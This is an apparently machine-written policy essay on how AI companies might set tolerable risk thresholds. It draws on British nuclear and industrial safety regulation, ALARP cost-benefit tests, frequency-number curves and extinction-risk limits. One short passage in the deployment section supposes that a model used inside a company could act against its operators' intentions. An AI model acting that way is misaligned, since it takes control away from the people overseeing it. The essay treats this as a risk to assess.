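# Tolerable Risk Thresholds for Deploying Advanced AI

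## What it means to tolerate a risk

On 21 May 2024, at a summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in Seoul, sixteen companies that develop AI models each promised to publish a safety framework. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral AI. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the number of signatories has since risen to twenty.

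The word "intolerable" has a history in safety regulation. Officials who license nuclear power stations separate the risks a society will tolerate, under certain conditions, from those it will not. Security scholars use a different method to draw a similar line between ordinary dangers and threats to the survival of a state or a people. The Seoul signatories adopted the vocabulary without settling on either method, so they left open how to decide whether a risk is intolerable.

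*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, sets out many of the procedures a company must follow. The company must monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold. It must take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose its thresholds, and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. It may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place, by the setting in which people use the model, or by something else, so long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it. Each company decides how likely or how bad a harm must be to count as "intolerable".

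As the Seoul summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Nine months later, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) still found no common definition or scale of intolerable AI risk, and proposed a definition. The definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", whether caused by misuse, malfunction or a chain of unintended events. This is a useful list of what might go wrong, but it does not separate a chance of such harm that people might live with from a chance they should refuse. The older regulatory vocabulary was designed to make that distinction.

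### Hazard, threat and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, intended or not. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, gives the example of water on a staircase in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff. A risk combines the likelihood of a specified harm over a specified time with the severity of that harm. An example is the chance that somebody in the house slips on those stairs this year and breaks a hip. In everyday speech, people who call something risky often mean only that the harm would be severe. HSE observed in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that someone who watches a steeplechaser gallop at a high fence and says "that's risky" may simply mean that a fall would be nasty. A regulator also needs to know the likelihood, and exactly which event it refers to.

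Even if the householder mops the stairs and fits a handrail, some chance of a fall remains. This remaining chance is called the residual risk, and it is never quite zero unless the activity stops altogether. HSE warns its staff to expect that harm will sometimes occur even where an employer has done everything the law requires.

In security studies, a threat is traditionally a danger to something valued from an actor who has both the capability and the intent to harm it. A burglar with a crowbar who has picked out a particular house is a threat to the people inside. The National Security Risk Assessment, the British government's survey of possible emergencies, covers both hazards and threats. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials can include an event if they have evidence that it is likely enough. They can also include an attack, without any estimate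 of its probability, if they have credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that security threats come from an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and that such behaviour is harder to estimate numerically than many safety concerns. ONR therefore applies its risk framework only to safety and judges security qualitatively. Advanced AI is hard to fit into this division because the same model might both cause an accident and help a criminal.

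The meanings of "hazard" and "threat" vary between sources. The Cabinet Office's *Glossary* (2012) for emergency planners confines "hazard" to accidental or natural events, while OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, uses "threat" for any circumstance that could create or increase risk. For AI, the wide sense of "hazard" and the narrow sense of "threat" are more practical. A model that can give useful advice on making a poison has that capability regardless of who uses it, and it helps to name the capability (the hazard) separately from the person who would use it to poison someone (the threat).

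The meaning of a risk figure also depends on whose risk it describes. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person dies from a given hazard. HSE gave the example of hang-gliding, where averaging the deaths over the whole population produces a tiny, meaningless number because the relevant risk is to people who hang-glide. Societal risk is the chance of single events that harm many people at once, such as a coach full of passengers leaving the road. Forty deaths in one coach crash disturb the public more than forty deaths in separate cars. HSE attributed this partly to the wider disruption a large accident causes and the questions it raises about who was responsible. A hazard that is very unlikely to occur but would kill a whole town can pose a small individual risk and a large societal one.

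### Tolerable, acceptable, intolerable

"Tolerable" was a new word in British discussion of industrial risk in the 1980s. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. Until then, most people in the field had treated the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Layfield thought the evaluation should be based on public opinion, but that the public lacked the information to form an opinion. HSE responded with its 1988 document on nuclear power, which it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry.

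Paragraph 10 of the revised text begins, "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." People who find a risk acceptable are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". People who tolerate a risk live with it to secure a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, and they expect to keep it under review and reduce it further if and as they can. ONR repeated this wording almost unchanged in 2024. HSE, which was moving its version to new web pages in 2025, said it did not intend to change the principles.

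The regulator's response to a risk depends on which of these words applies. The regulator rules out an intolerable risk in principle. Under HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the nuclear approach to other industries, an activity's benefits cannot make such a risk tolerable. The operator has to change the activity to reduce the risk, or give it up.

If the risk is tolerable, the regulator allows the activity but requires the operator to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. In cases between these extremes,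 the operator has to make its case and the regulator has to use judgement.

When a risk is acceptable, ONR's inspectors check that it is as low as the operator claims and then turn their attention elsewhere. The operator still has a legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions. British law contains no general duty to make a risk "tolerable"; ONR describes tolerability as its own policy for deciding where to focus its attention and how much to demand of operators.

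In practice, the limit on "intolerable" risk is also a little less strict than the word suggests. Some old nuclear stores hold so much dangerous material that shutting them down would not make them safe, because the material would remain. ONR may let such a site continue above the level it calls unacceptable if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Ruling out a risk works best while the activity that would create it can still be refused, which is an argument for deciding before the hazard exists.

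To be tolerable, a risk must bring some benefit, since nobody has reason to live with a danger that brings nothing. It must also be controlled, largely because the people who bear it may not have chosen it. A rock climber chooses the climb and can turn back, but people who live below a dam may have had no say in its construction. HSE used dams as an example because those nearby carry the risk while people living further away share the benefits. It argued that since such people do not take the risk of their own free will, everyone should be satisfied that it is under proper control. Review is necessary because technology makes new precautions affordable and people come to expect higher standards. A review can also favour the operator, and HSE tells its inspectors to accept looser controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than they had believed.

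A risk can therefore stop being tolerable without growing, for instance because its benefit has gone. It also follows that tolerability is a judgement made for a society as a whole. HSE conceded in 2001 that not everyone need accept a tolerable risk or agree without reservation to have it imposed on them. OPSS blurs the distinction between tolerable and acceptable by defining tolerability as "the acceptability of a perceived risk", judged by society's current values, though it too says that benefit and effective control usually influence the judgement. The 1992 usage is worth keeping because it lets a regulator permit an activity and still demand improvements.

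### Limits, triggers and targets

The word "threshold" can also cause confusion because people use it for limits, triggers and targets. Suppose a dam has three marks on its water gauge. The red mark near the top is a limit, and the operator's licence forbids letting the reservoir rise past it. The amber mark, some way below, is a trigger. When the water reaches it, the operator must open the spillway gates and warn the villages downstream, and may then keep running the dam. The green mark, lower still, is a target, which is the level the engineers try to hold in an ordinary season. If the water stays above it for a week, nobody has to do anything in particular, though an inspector may ask why.

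Safety regulators use all of these, but do not always label them as clearly as the gauge does. For materials such as asbestos and lead, HSE set a limit on personal exposure that employers must never exceed, and required them to reduce exposure further wherever reasonably practicable. HSE's "benchmark" for new plant, which older plant need not necessarily meet, is closer to a target. ONR draws numerical lines between tolerable and unacceptable risk that look like limits on a diagram, but only those that come from radiation law have legal force. The others are guidance for inspectors. An operator who crosses one of these guidance lines has to justify carrying on and may face an order to stop, so in practice the line works much like a trigger.

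In AI policy, "threshold" most often means a trigger. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold for its 166 expert respondents as a point above which additional safeguards are necessary. It uses "red line" for a limit, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but notes that no definition of the term is universally accepted. The company frameworks that followed Seoul also mostly contain triggers. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), a model that reaches a high-risk capability triggers specific assessments and protective measures under these frameworks.

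The Seoul text treats a threshold as both a trigger and a limit. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" reads like a trigger for adding safeguards, but elsewhere the companies promise to continue only if they judge that residual risk will stay below the threshold, which makes it a limit. At a dam, one gauge can serve both purposes because opening the gates lowers the water. Safeguards on an AI model, such as filters and user checks, reduce the chance that someone uses it to cause harm, but they usually don't change its underlying abilities. A company that defines its threshold as an ability can therefore tell when to add safeguards, but it needs another measure to tell whether they were enough.

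### Advanced AI and deployment

Schuett and colleagues defined advanced AI for their experts as highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model is the trained program, and a system is that program together with the tools, filters and interface around it. This definition excludes a program that only plays chess, however well it plays. The Seoul signatories used the narrower term "frontier AI", which covers only those models and systems that also match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore drop out of this class just because a rival has overtaken it, even though it has become no safer.

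Deploying a model means putting it to work, whether for the public or within a company. A company that has an unreleased model write its software or run its experiments has deployed that model. The Seoul signatories did not define deployment, but they undertook to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. At least one developer has since explicitly included its own use of models. Its framework, in a November 2025 version posted by METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, covers the models it develops, puts on the market "or use[s]".

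A model can pose risks before its public release, just as the dam endangers the valley from the day its reservoir fills, whether or not it has sold any electricity. Keeping a model inside the company removes some hazards, chiefly misuse by outsiders. But it doesn't stop a model with access to the company's computers from acting against its operators' intentions, and a company that checks its models only at public release will discover such behavior late.

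## Limits on the risk to one person

A company checking a model before anyone uses it needs a standard to compare it with. In its document on nuclear power, HSE gave operators yearly limits on the chance that a plant kills any given person. It later offered the same limits to other industries as guidelines.

### Three regions

HSE draws its framework as a triangle with three bands, in which risk rises from bottom to top. An activity's height in the triangle depends on the risk to individuals and on how much concern the hazard causes in society. HSE sets numerical boundaries between the bands for one person's risk of death.

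| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may go on if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it periodically |
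| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

The "one person" in these figures is usually hypothetical. Assessors calculate the risk to someone in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near a chemical. This lets the regulator judge a hazard before anyone has been exposed to it.

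The framework combines three ways of deciding how much safety is enough, which HSE calls "pure" criteria. The equity criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so nobody may bear a risk above a fixed maximum, however much other people gain. Under the utility criterion, the regulator compares the cost of a precaution with the value of the harm it prevents. The technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances.

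Each of these criteria causes trouble when a regulator uses it alone. Regulators who rely on equity often reason from unrealistic worst cases, and the resulting precautions can cost far more than they are worth. Comparing only costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to one person, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk to a few people. HSE pointed out that the technology criterion would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

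In the combined framework, the equity criterion governs the unacceptable region, where benefits do not count, and the utility criterion predominates in the tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. The technology criterion supplements both throughout, mainly because HSE expects every operator to follow established good practice whatever the risk estimate. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even if it runs for only a minute. The framework can include both a fixed maximum and a cost comparison because the comparison applies only to risks below the maximum.

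Very few activities are banned outright. In 1967, for example, British regulations prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns readily from a solid into a vapour, which made exposure very hard to control. As an exception to the limits, HSE accepts that firefighters and other rescuers may briefly face risks in the unacceptable region to save lives.

### Where the numbers came from

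In 1992, HSE based its limit for workers on the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted. It began with the few radiation workers whose yearly dose came close to 15 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose), which the National Radiological Protection Board advised employers not to exceed regularly. Their risk of death was about the same as that of offshore oil workers, miners at the face and roofers. The statistics had gaps, but a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year seemed to be the most that any substantial group accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. HSE therefore took 1 in 1,000 a year as the limit for any substantial group of workers over a large part of their working lives.

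Basing a limit on past fatality rates means using the risk workers have already faced to decide how much they may be asked to accept. This is a defensible starting point, but fatality statistics don't show whether a roofer accepted the danger willingly or needed the wages.

HSE considered it "clear" that the most risk any member of the public should tolerate from a single large plant must be at least ten times lower than the workers' limit, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. There is reason for some reduction, since people demand that risks imposed on them be far smaller than those they choose, and a plant's neighbours draw no pay from it. However, HSE did not calculate the factor of ten. It then observed that 1 in 10,000 was, "as it happens", also the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. That comparison helps people picture the limit, but HSE did not derive the limit from it.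 The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because someone living beside a plant that only just met the limit would face the plant's risk in addition to the risk from traffic.

The lower boundary was based on how small a risk has to be before people stop changing their behaviour because of it. HSE settled on 1 in a million a year, about the chance of being electrocuted at home. In 2001 HSE also compared this with the total risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million a year increases that total by one part in ten thousand.

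Michael Barnes QC, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested a maximum of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public, ten times stricter than HSE's limit. HSE interpreted this as Barnes's condition for accepting that particular station, rather than a limit for every industrial plant. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve this and that assessors could measure it.

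Barnes also proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE thought this useful to managers but declined to make it a standard of tolerability, because the average depends on which workers are counted. A plant could lower its average without making anyone safer by including office staff who never go near the radiation.

The stricter figure for new stations matches one in HSE's advice on housing near chemical plants. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Below 1 in a million it raises no safety objection, and between the two it looks more closely at factors such as the number and vulnerability of the residents. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses is fairly cheap, but making a plant safer for houses already beside it can be very expensive. The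 same reasoning would support a stricter limit for an AI model that a company has not yet released than for one that thousands of businesses already depend on.

### Working out what is reasonably practicable

The test of gross disproportion that ALARP relies on goes back to the 1949 case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer could decline a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk was insignificant in comparison.

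Most operators never do this calculation. They follow good practice, and HSE assumes that industry balanced cost and risk correctly when it formally adopted that practice, unless the practice is out of date. Calculation becomes more important for large investments where no established practice exists. For chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced the decision to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

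To answer the second question in money, an operator needs a value for preventing a death. The guidance used a 2008 figure of about £1.65 million, which is not the price of any one person's life. HSE explained the earlier value of £1 million by supposing that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 such people would pay £1 million, and the reduction would prevent one death among them on average.

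Suppose that twenty people work near a storage tank, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. This is within the tolerable region. An automatic shut-off valve would cost £300,000, last 25 years and halve the risk to 1 in 10,000. The calculation, leaving out injuries, damage to property and any discounting of future costs and benefits, goes as follows:

1. The valve reduces each worker's yearly risk by 1 in 10,000.
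2. Twenty workers over 25 years make 500 worker-years, so the valve prevents 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 deaths on average.
3. At £1.65 million per death, the benefit is worth £82,500.
4. The cost is £300,000 ÷ £82,500, or about 3.6 times the benefit.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would leave the valve out. Under ALARP, the operator must fit it unless a ratio of 3.6 counts as grossly disproportionate. In its guidance, HSE assumed that the permitted ratio, or disproportion factor, is never less than 1 in the tolerable region and rises as the risk approaches the unacceptable region. HSE mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum but conceded that how the factor changes between those values was "still unclear". The operator would have to fit the valve if the factor were 5, but not if it were 2. HSE excludes the operator's ability to pay from the assessment.

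The nuclear industry conventionally applies a factor of 10 at the upper boundary of this range and 1 at the lower, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a study that the UK government commissioned from a group led by the economist John Fingleton. The courts have been less consistent. In *Quantum v Baker*, the Supreme Court described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that refers only to what is reasonably practicable, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The Taskforce wanted the government to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality, which would remove much of the deliberate bias towards safety.

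### Other ways to fix a limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in proportion to the risks people already face. Under its 1986 policy statement, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living near the plant should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should likewise not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In practice, the NRC treats these goals as about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt deaths and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer deaths. Because the goals are targets, it is fairer to compare them with HSE's figure of 1 in a million, which lies between them, than with its public limit of 1 in 10,000. The goals also change as other risks change. If American roads became much safer, for example, the goal for reactor accidents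 would tighten even if reactors stayed the same.

American courts asked instead when a risk is large enough to regulate. In 1980 the US Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had tried to lower the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court struck down the new standard because OSHA had not first shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk.

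Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant. Stevens left the agency to decide where in the millionfold range between these odds a risk becomes significant, and wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

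People often cite the benzene case as the source of a 1 in 1,000 limit. Justice Stevens offered the figure only as an example and did not say whether it applied to a year or a lifetime. OSHA later applied it to a working life of 45 years, which is about 1 in 45,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year, which allows about 45 times as much risk. A threshold that doesn't state a time period can be misread by at least that much.

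Aviation has the strictest-sounding limit. American and European regulators expect each possible catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure is based on accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to the aircraft's systems. That gave one in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them.

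The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to a single type of failure, and an aircraft may have a hundred types. Even if each stayed within its limit, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year could face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from system failures. For a pilot who flies 800 hours, the risk would be about 1 in 12,500. Both risks are in the same range as HSE's limits. The method also requires engineers to have a fairly complete list of what can fail, which is reasonable to expect for an airliner but much harder to produce for a general-purpose AI model.

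European railway engineers can set a safety requirement without choosing a numerical limit. The railway safety standard EN 50126 describes a French principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Designers may accept more risk in one part of the system if they make up for it elsewhere. Nobody has to reopen the argument about how many deaths are tolerable, because passengers already use the old system. However, the principle only works if there is an existing system to compare against. A driverless metro has an obvious predecessor, but a machine that does something new may have none, or several with very different safety records.

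HSE, the NRC, the aviation authorities and the railway engineers all started from existing death or accident rates. A regulator of advanced AI could use any of their numbers, but would have to justify them differently, because there is no comparable record of severe accidents with such systems.

### Arbitrary limits that "rarely bite"

HSE's limits can seem arbitrary. They are round numbers, a factor of ten apart, and one rests on a judgement about what seemed clear. HSE does not really deny this. It describes the limits as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", which it drew from long experience of dealing with those affected and may adapt to public concerns. This is a fair answer for the British system because, under ALARP, an operator whose risk is just under 1 in 10,000 must still keep reducing it. Moving the limit to 1 in 8,000 would therefore make little difference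 to most plants. The exact number would matter a great deal in a system where operators had no further duty once they were under the limit.

A more awkward complaint is that hardly anyone faces a risk near the upper limits. HSE itself admitted that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 for workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE explained that it had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and that they reflect international agreements. It added that a hazard bad enough to reach the limits will usually have caused public concern already, and that this concern often matters far more to the decision.

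In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain a year, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks on heaters, because the national average did not show the danger to their tenants. The upper limits may also discourage operators from making dangerous proposals, but fatality statistics cannot show how often that happens.

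In the nuclear industry the dispute is about the lower boundary, which critics think has too much effect. ONR converts 1 in a million into a radiation dose of 0.02 mSv a year for someone living near a site, using the standard estimate that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

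ONR treats the figure as the point at which its inspectors need not press for further improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that operators and inspectors had come to treat it as a target. One reactor developer added expensive air filters whose effect was equivalent to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Taskforce was asked to modernise regulation and picked cases that illustrated excess, so its examples do not establish how common the problem is. Its best evidence is that regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although their estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Each improvement thus became the baseline for further demands, a known hazard of any duty to keep reducing risk.

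This criticism has not yet changed the framework itself. In June 2025, HSE undertook to keep the framework's principles and was reviewing only the ALARP guidelines it gives its inspectors. The UK government's reply to the Taskforce, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), likewise excluded the framework and the legal dose limits from review. The government promised that an expert panel would define "tolerable" and the related terms for nuclear use by June 2026, and that legislation would define "grossly disproportionate". By late September the risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to a Centre for British Progress analysis reported in Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The website nuclear-news (2026) reported, in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear*, that ONR planned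 to publish its revised assessment principles in December 2026.

The United States may go further. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported that the NRC has proposed dropping "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. For fifty years this rule has required operators to reduce radiation exposure below the legal limits where they can. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called it "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies to adopt ever more stringent measures and left them unsure what counted as reasonable. Without the rule, an operator could stop at the dose limit, and the public's protection would depend much more on whether the NRC had set that limit correctly.

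## Limits on accidents that kill many people, and on extinction

A limit on the risk to one person does not account for how many people might die together. Suppose that each of 10,000 people living around a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because of it. If the deaths are unconnected, about one person dies each year. If the only danger is an explosion that would kill everyone, all 10,000 people die together about once in 10,000 years. The individual risk is the same in both cases and equals HSE's limit for the public.

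A crowd can also form where nobody faces much individual risk. In 1992 HSE gave the example of a supermarket near a chemical works, on land where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper's risk is very small because they are there so briefly, but an accident during opening hours would be a disaster. In its planning advice, HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 people at peak times as equivalent to ten houses.

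### Frequency-number curves

Safety analysts describe the risk of accidents that kill many people with a frequency-number (FN) curve. They list the accidents an installation could have and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. Then, for each number N, they add the frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people and plot the total against N. Both scales are usually logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten.

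A fuel depot might have three possible accidents: a fire that kills 5 people once in 1,000 years, an explosion that kills 60 once in 10,000 years, and a bigger explosion that kills 400 once in 20,000 years. Only the bigger explosion kills at least 400 people, so the curve's value at 400 deaths is 1 in 20,000 a year. Both explosions kill at least 60, so the value at 60 deaths is the sum of their frequencies, 3 in 20,000 a year. All three accidents kill at least 5, so the value at 5 deaths is about 1 in 870 a year.

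A regulator can mark a limit on the same chart. In 2001 HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. This limit applies to a single major industrial activity that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical site that wants to keep operating beside a housing estate. The depot is within the limit, since 3 in 20,000 is about 1 in 6,700. Some bills on AI also use a figure of 50 deaths, but HSE's criterion depends on both the number of deaths and their frequency.

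The regulator needs a line through that point to judge accidents of other sizes. HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical sites assumed a line with a slope of −1, on which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The limit for 400 deaths is then 1 in 40,000 a year. The depot's bigger explosion is twice as frequent as this limit allows, so the depot fails after all.

### Canvey Island

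The 50-death limit goes back to a planning dispute on the Thames. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on chemical safety, the dispute was over a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another oil refinery near Canvey Island. HSE commissioned a study of all hazardous installations in the area and published the first report in 1978. The study led to safety improvements that, by HSE's account, reduced the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

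The limit therefore reflects one political decision about one place, made by ministers after the industry was already there. Officials have also changed the number of deaths attached to it. In a study of the transport of dangerous substances, which HSE summarised in 1992, an advisory committee put the Canvey limit at 500 deaths once in 5,000 years. By 2001 HSE was using the same frequency for 50 deaths. On a line with a slope of −1, the later version is ten times stricter.

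In 1992 HSE also looked at the Thames Barrier, which was specified to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE took this as roughly the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate when it had little choice, and thought people might reasonably demand a lower figure where they did have a choice, as with nuclear power. It added that any reactor in a national programme could have the accident, so the combined risk matters more than the risk from one reactor. The combined risk also matters more for AI models, because if a regulator sets a limit for each model separately, the total risk can grow with every new release.

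HSE warned that its criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Even for chemical sites, HSE's later guidance described risks above the "intolerable" line as "uncomfortably high" and said that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It asked operators to take inexpensive precautions voluntarily and hoped for larger improvements when they replaced old plant. Officials estimated that roughly 50 of Britain's 1,400 or so major chemical sites exceeded the limit.

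### Extending the line to everyone

This criterion may not suit a stadium, and it certainly can't be applied to human extinction as it stands. Extending it that far is still useful because it shows how much depends on assumptions that hardly matter at a chemical works. The two lines in the table start from 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. On the steeper line, with a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

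| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | 8 in 10²¹ (a billion trillion) |

At every point on the shallower line, the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency is 0.01 deaths a year. By this measure, the death of everyone alive counts as exactly as bad as 160 million separate accidents with 50 deaths each. The steeper line gives large disasters extra weight, beyond their number of deaths. The committee that studied dangerous transport made no such adjustment, and HSE's chemical guidance noted that research had questioned the practice. But these judgements were about industrial accidents, so they are poor evidence on whether human extinction would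 be worse than the number of deaths alone implies.

The individual limit allows far more risk. If a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's own risk is 1 in 10,000, which is just within HSE's limit for the public. Used alone, that limit would allow a chance of extinction of about 1% per century, or an average of 800,000 deaths a year. This is 80 million times the risk that the shallower line allows, and the shallower line allows about 160 million times as much as the steeper one.

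That gap is too wide to derive a limit for extinction from the British numbers. Choosing a slope means deciding how much worse extinction is than a chemical explosion. The comparison does support the weaker conclusion that any method counting the deaths together produces a limit far below 1 in 10,000.

Experience cannot show whether a hazard meets such a limit. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. They derived it from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The estimate is only an upper bound, and it is nearly a million times higher than the limit on the shallower line. The researcher Seth Baum cautions that it leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation.

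Some published estimates of the extinction risk from AI are so high that the choice of line makes no difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from AI that does not share human goals at one in ten over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's individual limit for the public. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh stresses that such figures are subjective and based on little evidence. The choice of line matters most when the estimated risk is low but not zero. For example, a yearly chance of one in a million is one-hundredth of the individual limit but 800,000 times the limit on the shallower line.

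### A limit of zero

Some people would refuse to set any limit above zero for the probability of extinction. HSE gave this view some support in 2001, when it wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE did not mention extinction, but extinction is the clearest candidate. People expect to review the risks they tolerate and tighten the controls, but nobody would be left to do so after an extinction.

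A limit of zero forbids almost everything. Nobody can prove that a new crop or a space probe has exactly no chance of starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, and HSE wrote in 1992 that even a very remote risk "could just turn up". Refusing a technology can also be dangerous. A ban on rockets would remove one remote hazard but also the means of deflecting an asteroid, so a strict limit of zero would rule out both having rockets and not having them.

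A more workable policy is to refuse a particular activity without demanding zero risk in general. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria". The molecules of these organisms would be mirror images of those in all existing life, and the biologists thought it likely that the bacteria would resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They could argue for a halt without a numerical limit because they had identified a specific mechanism and nobody yet depended on the technology.

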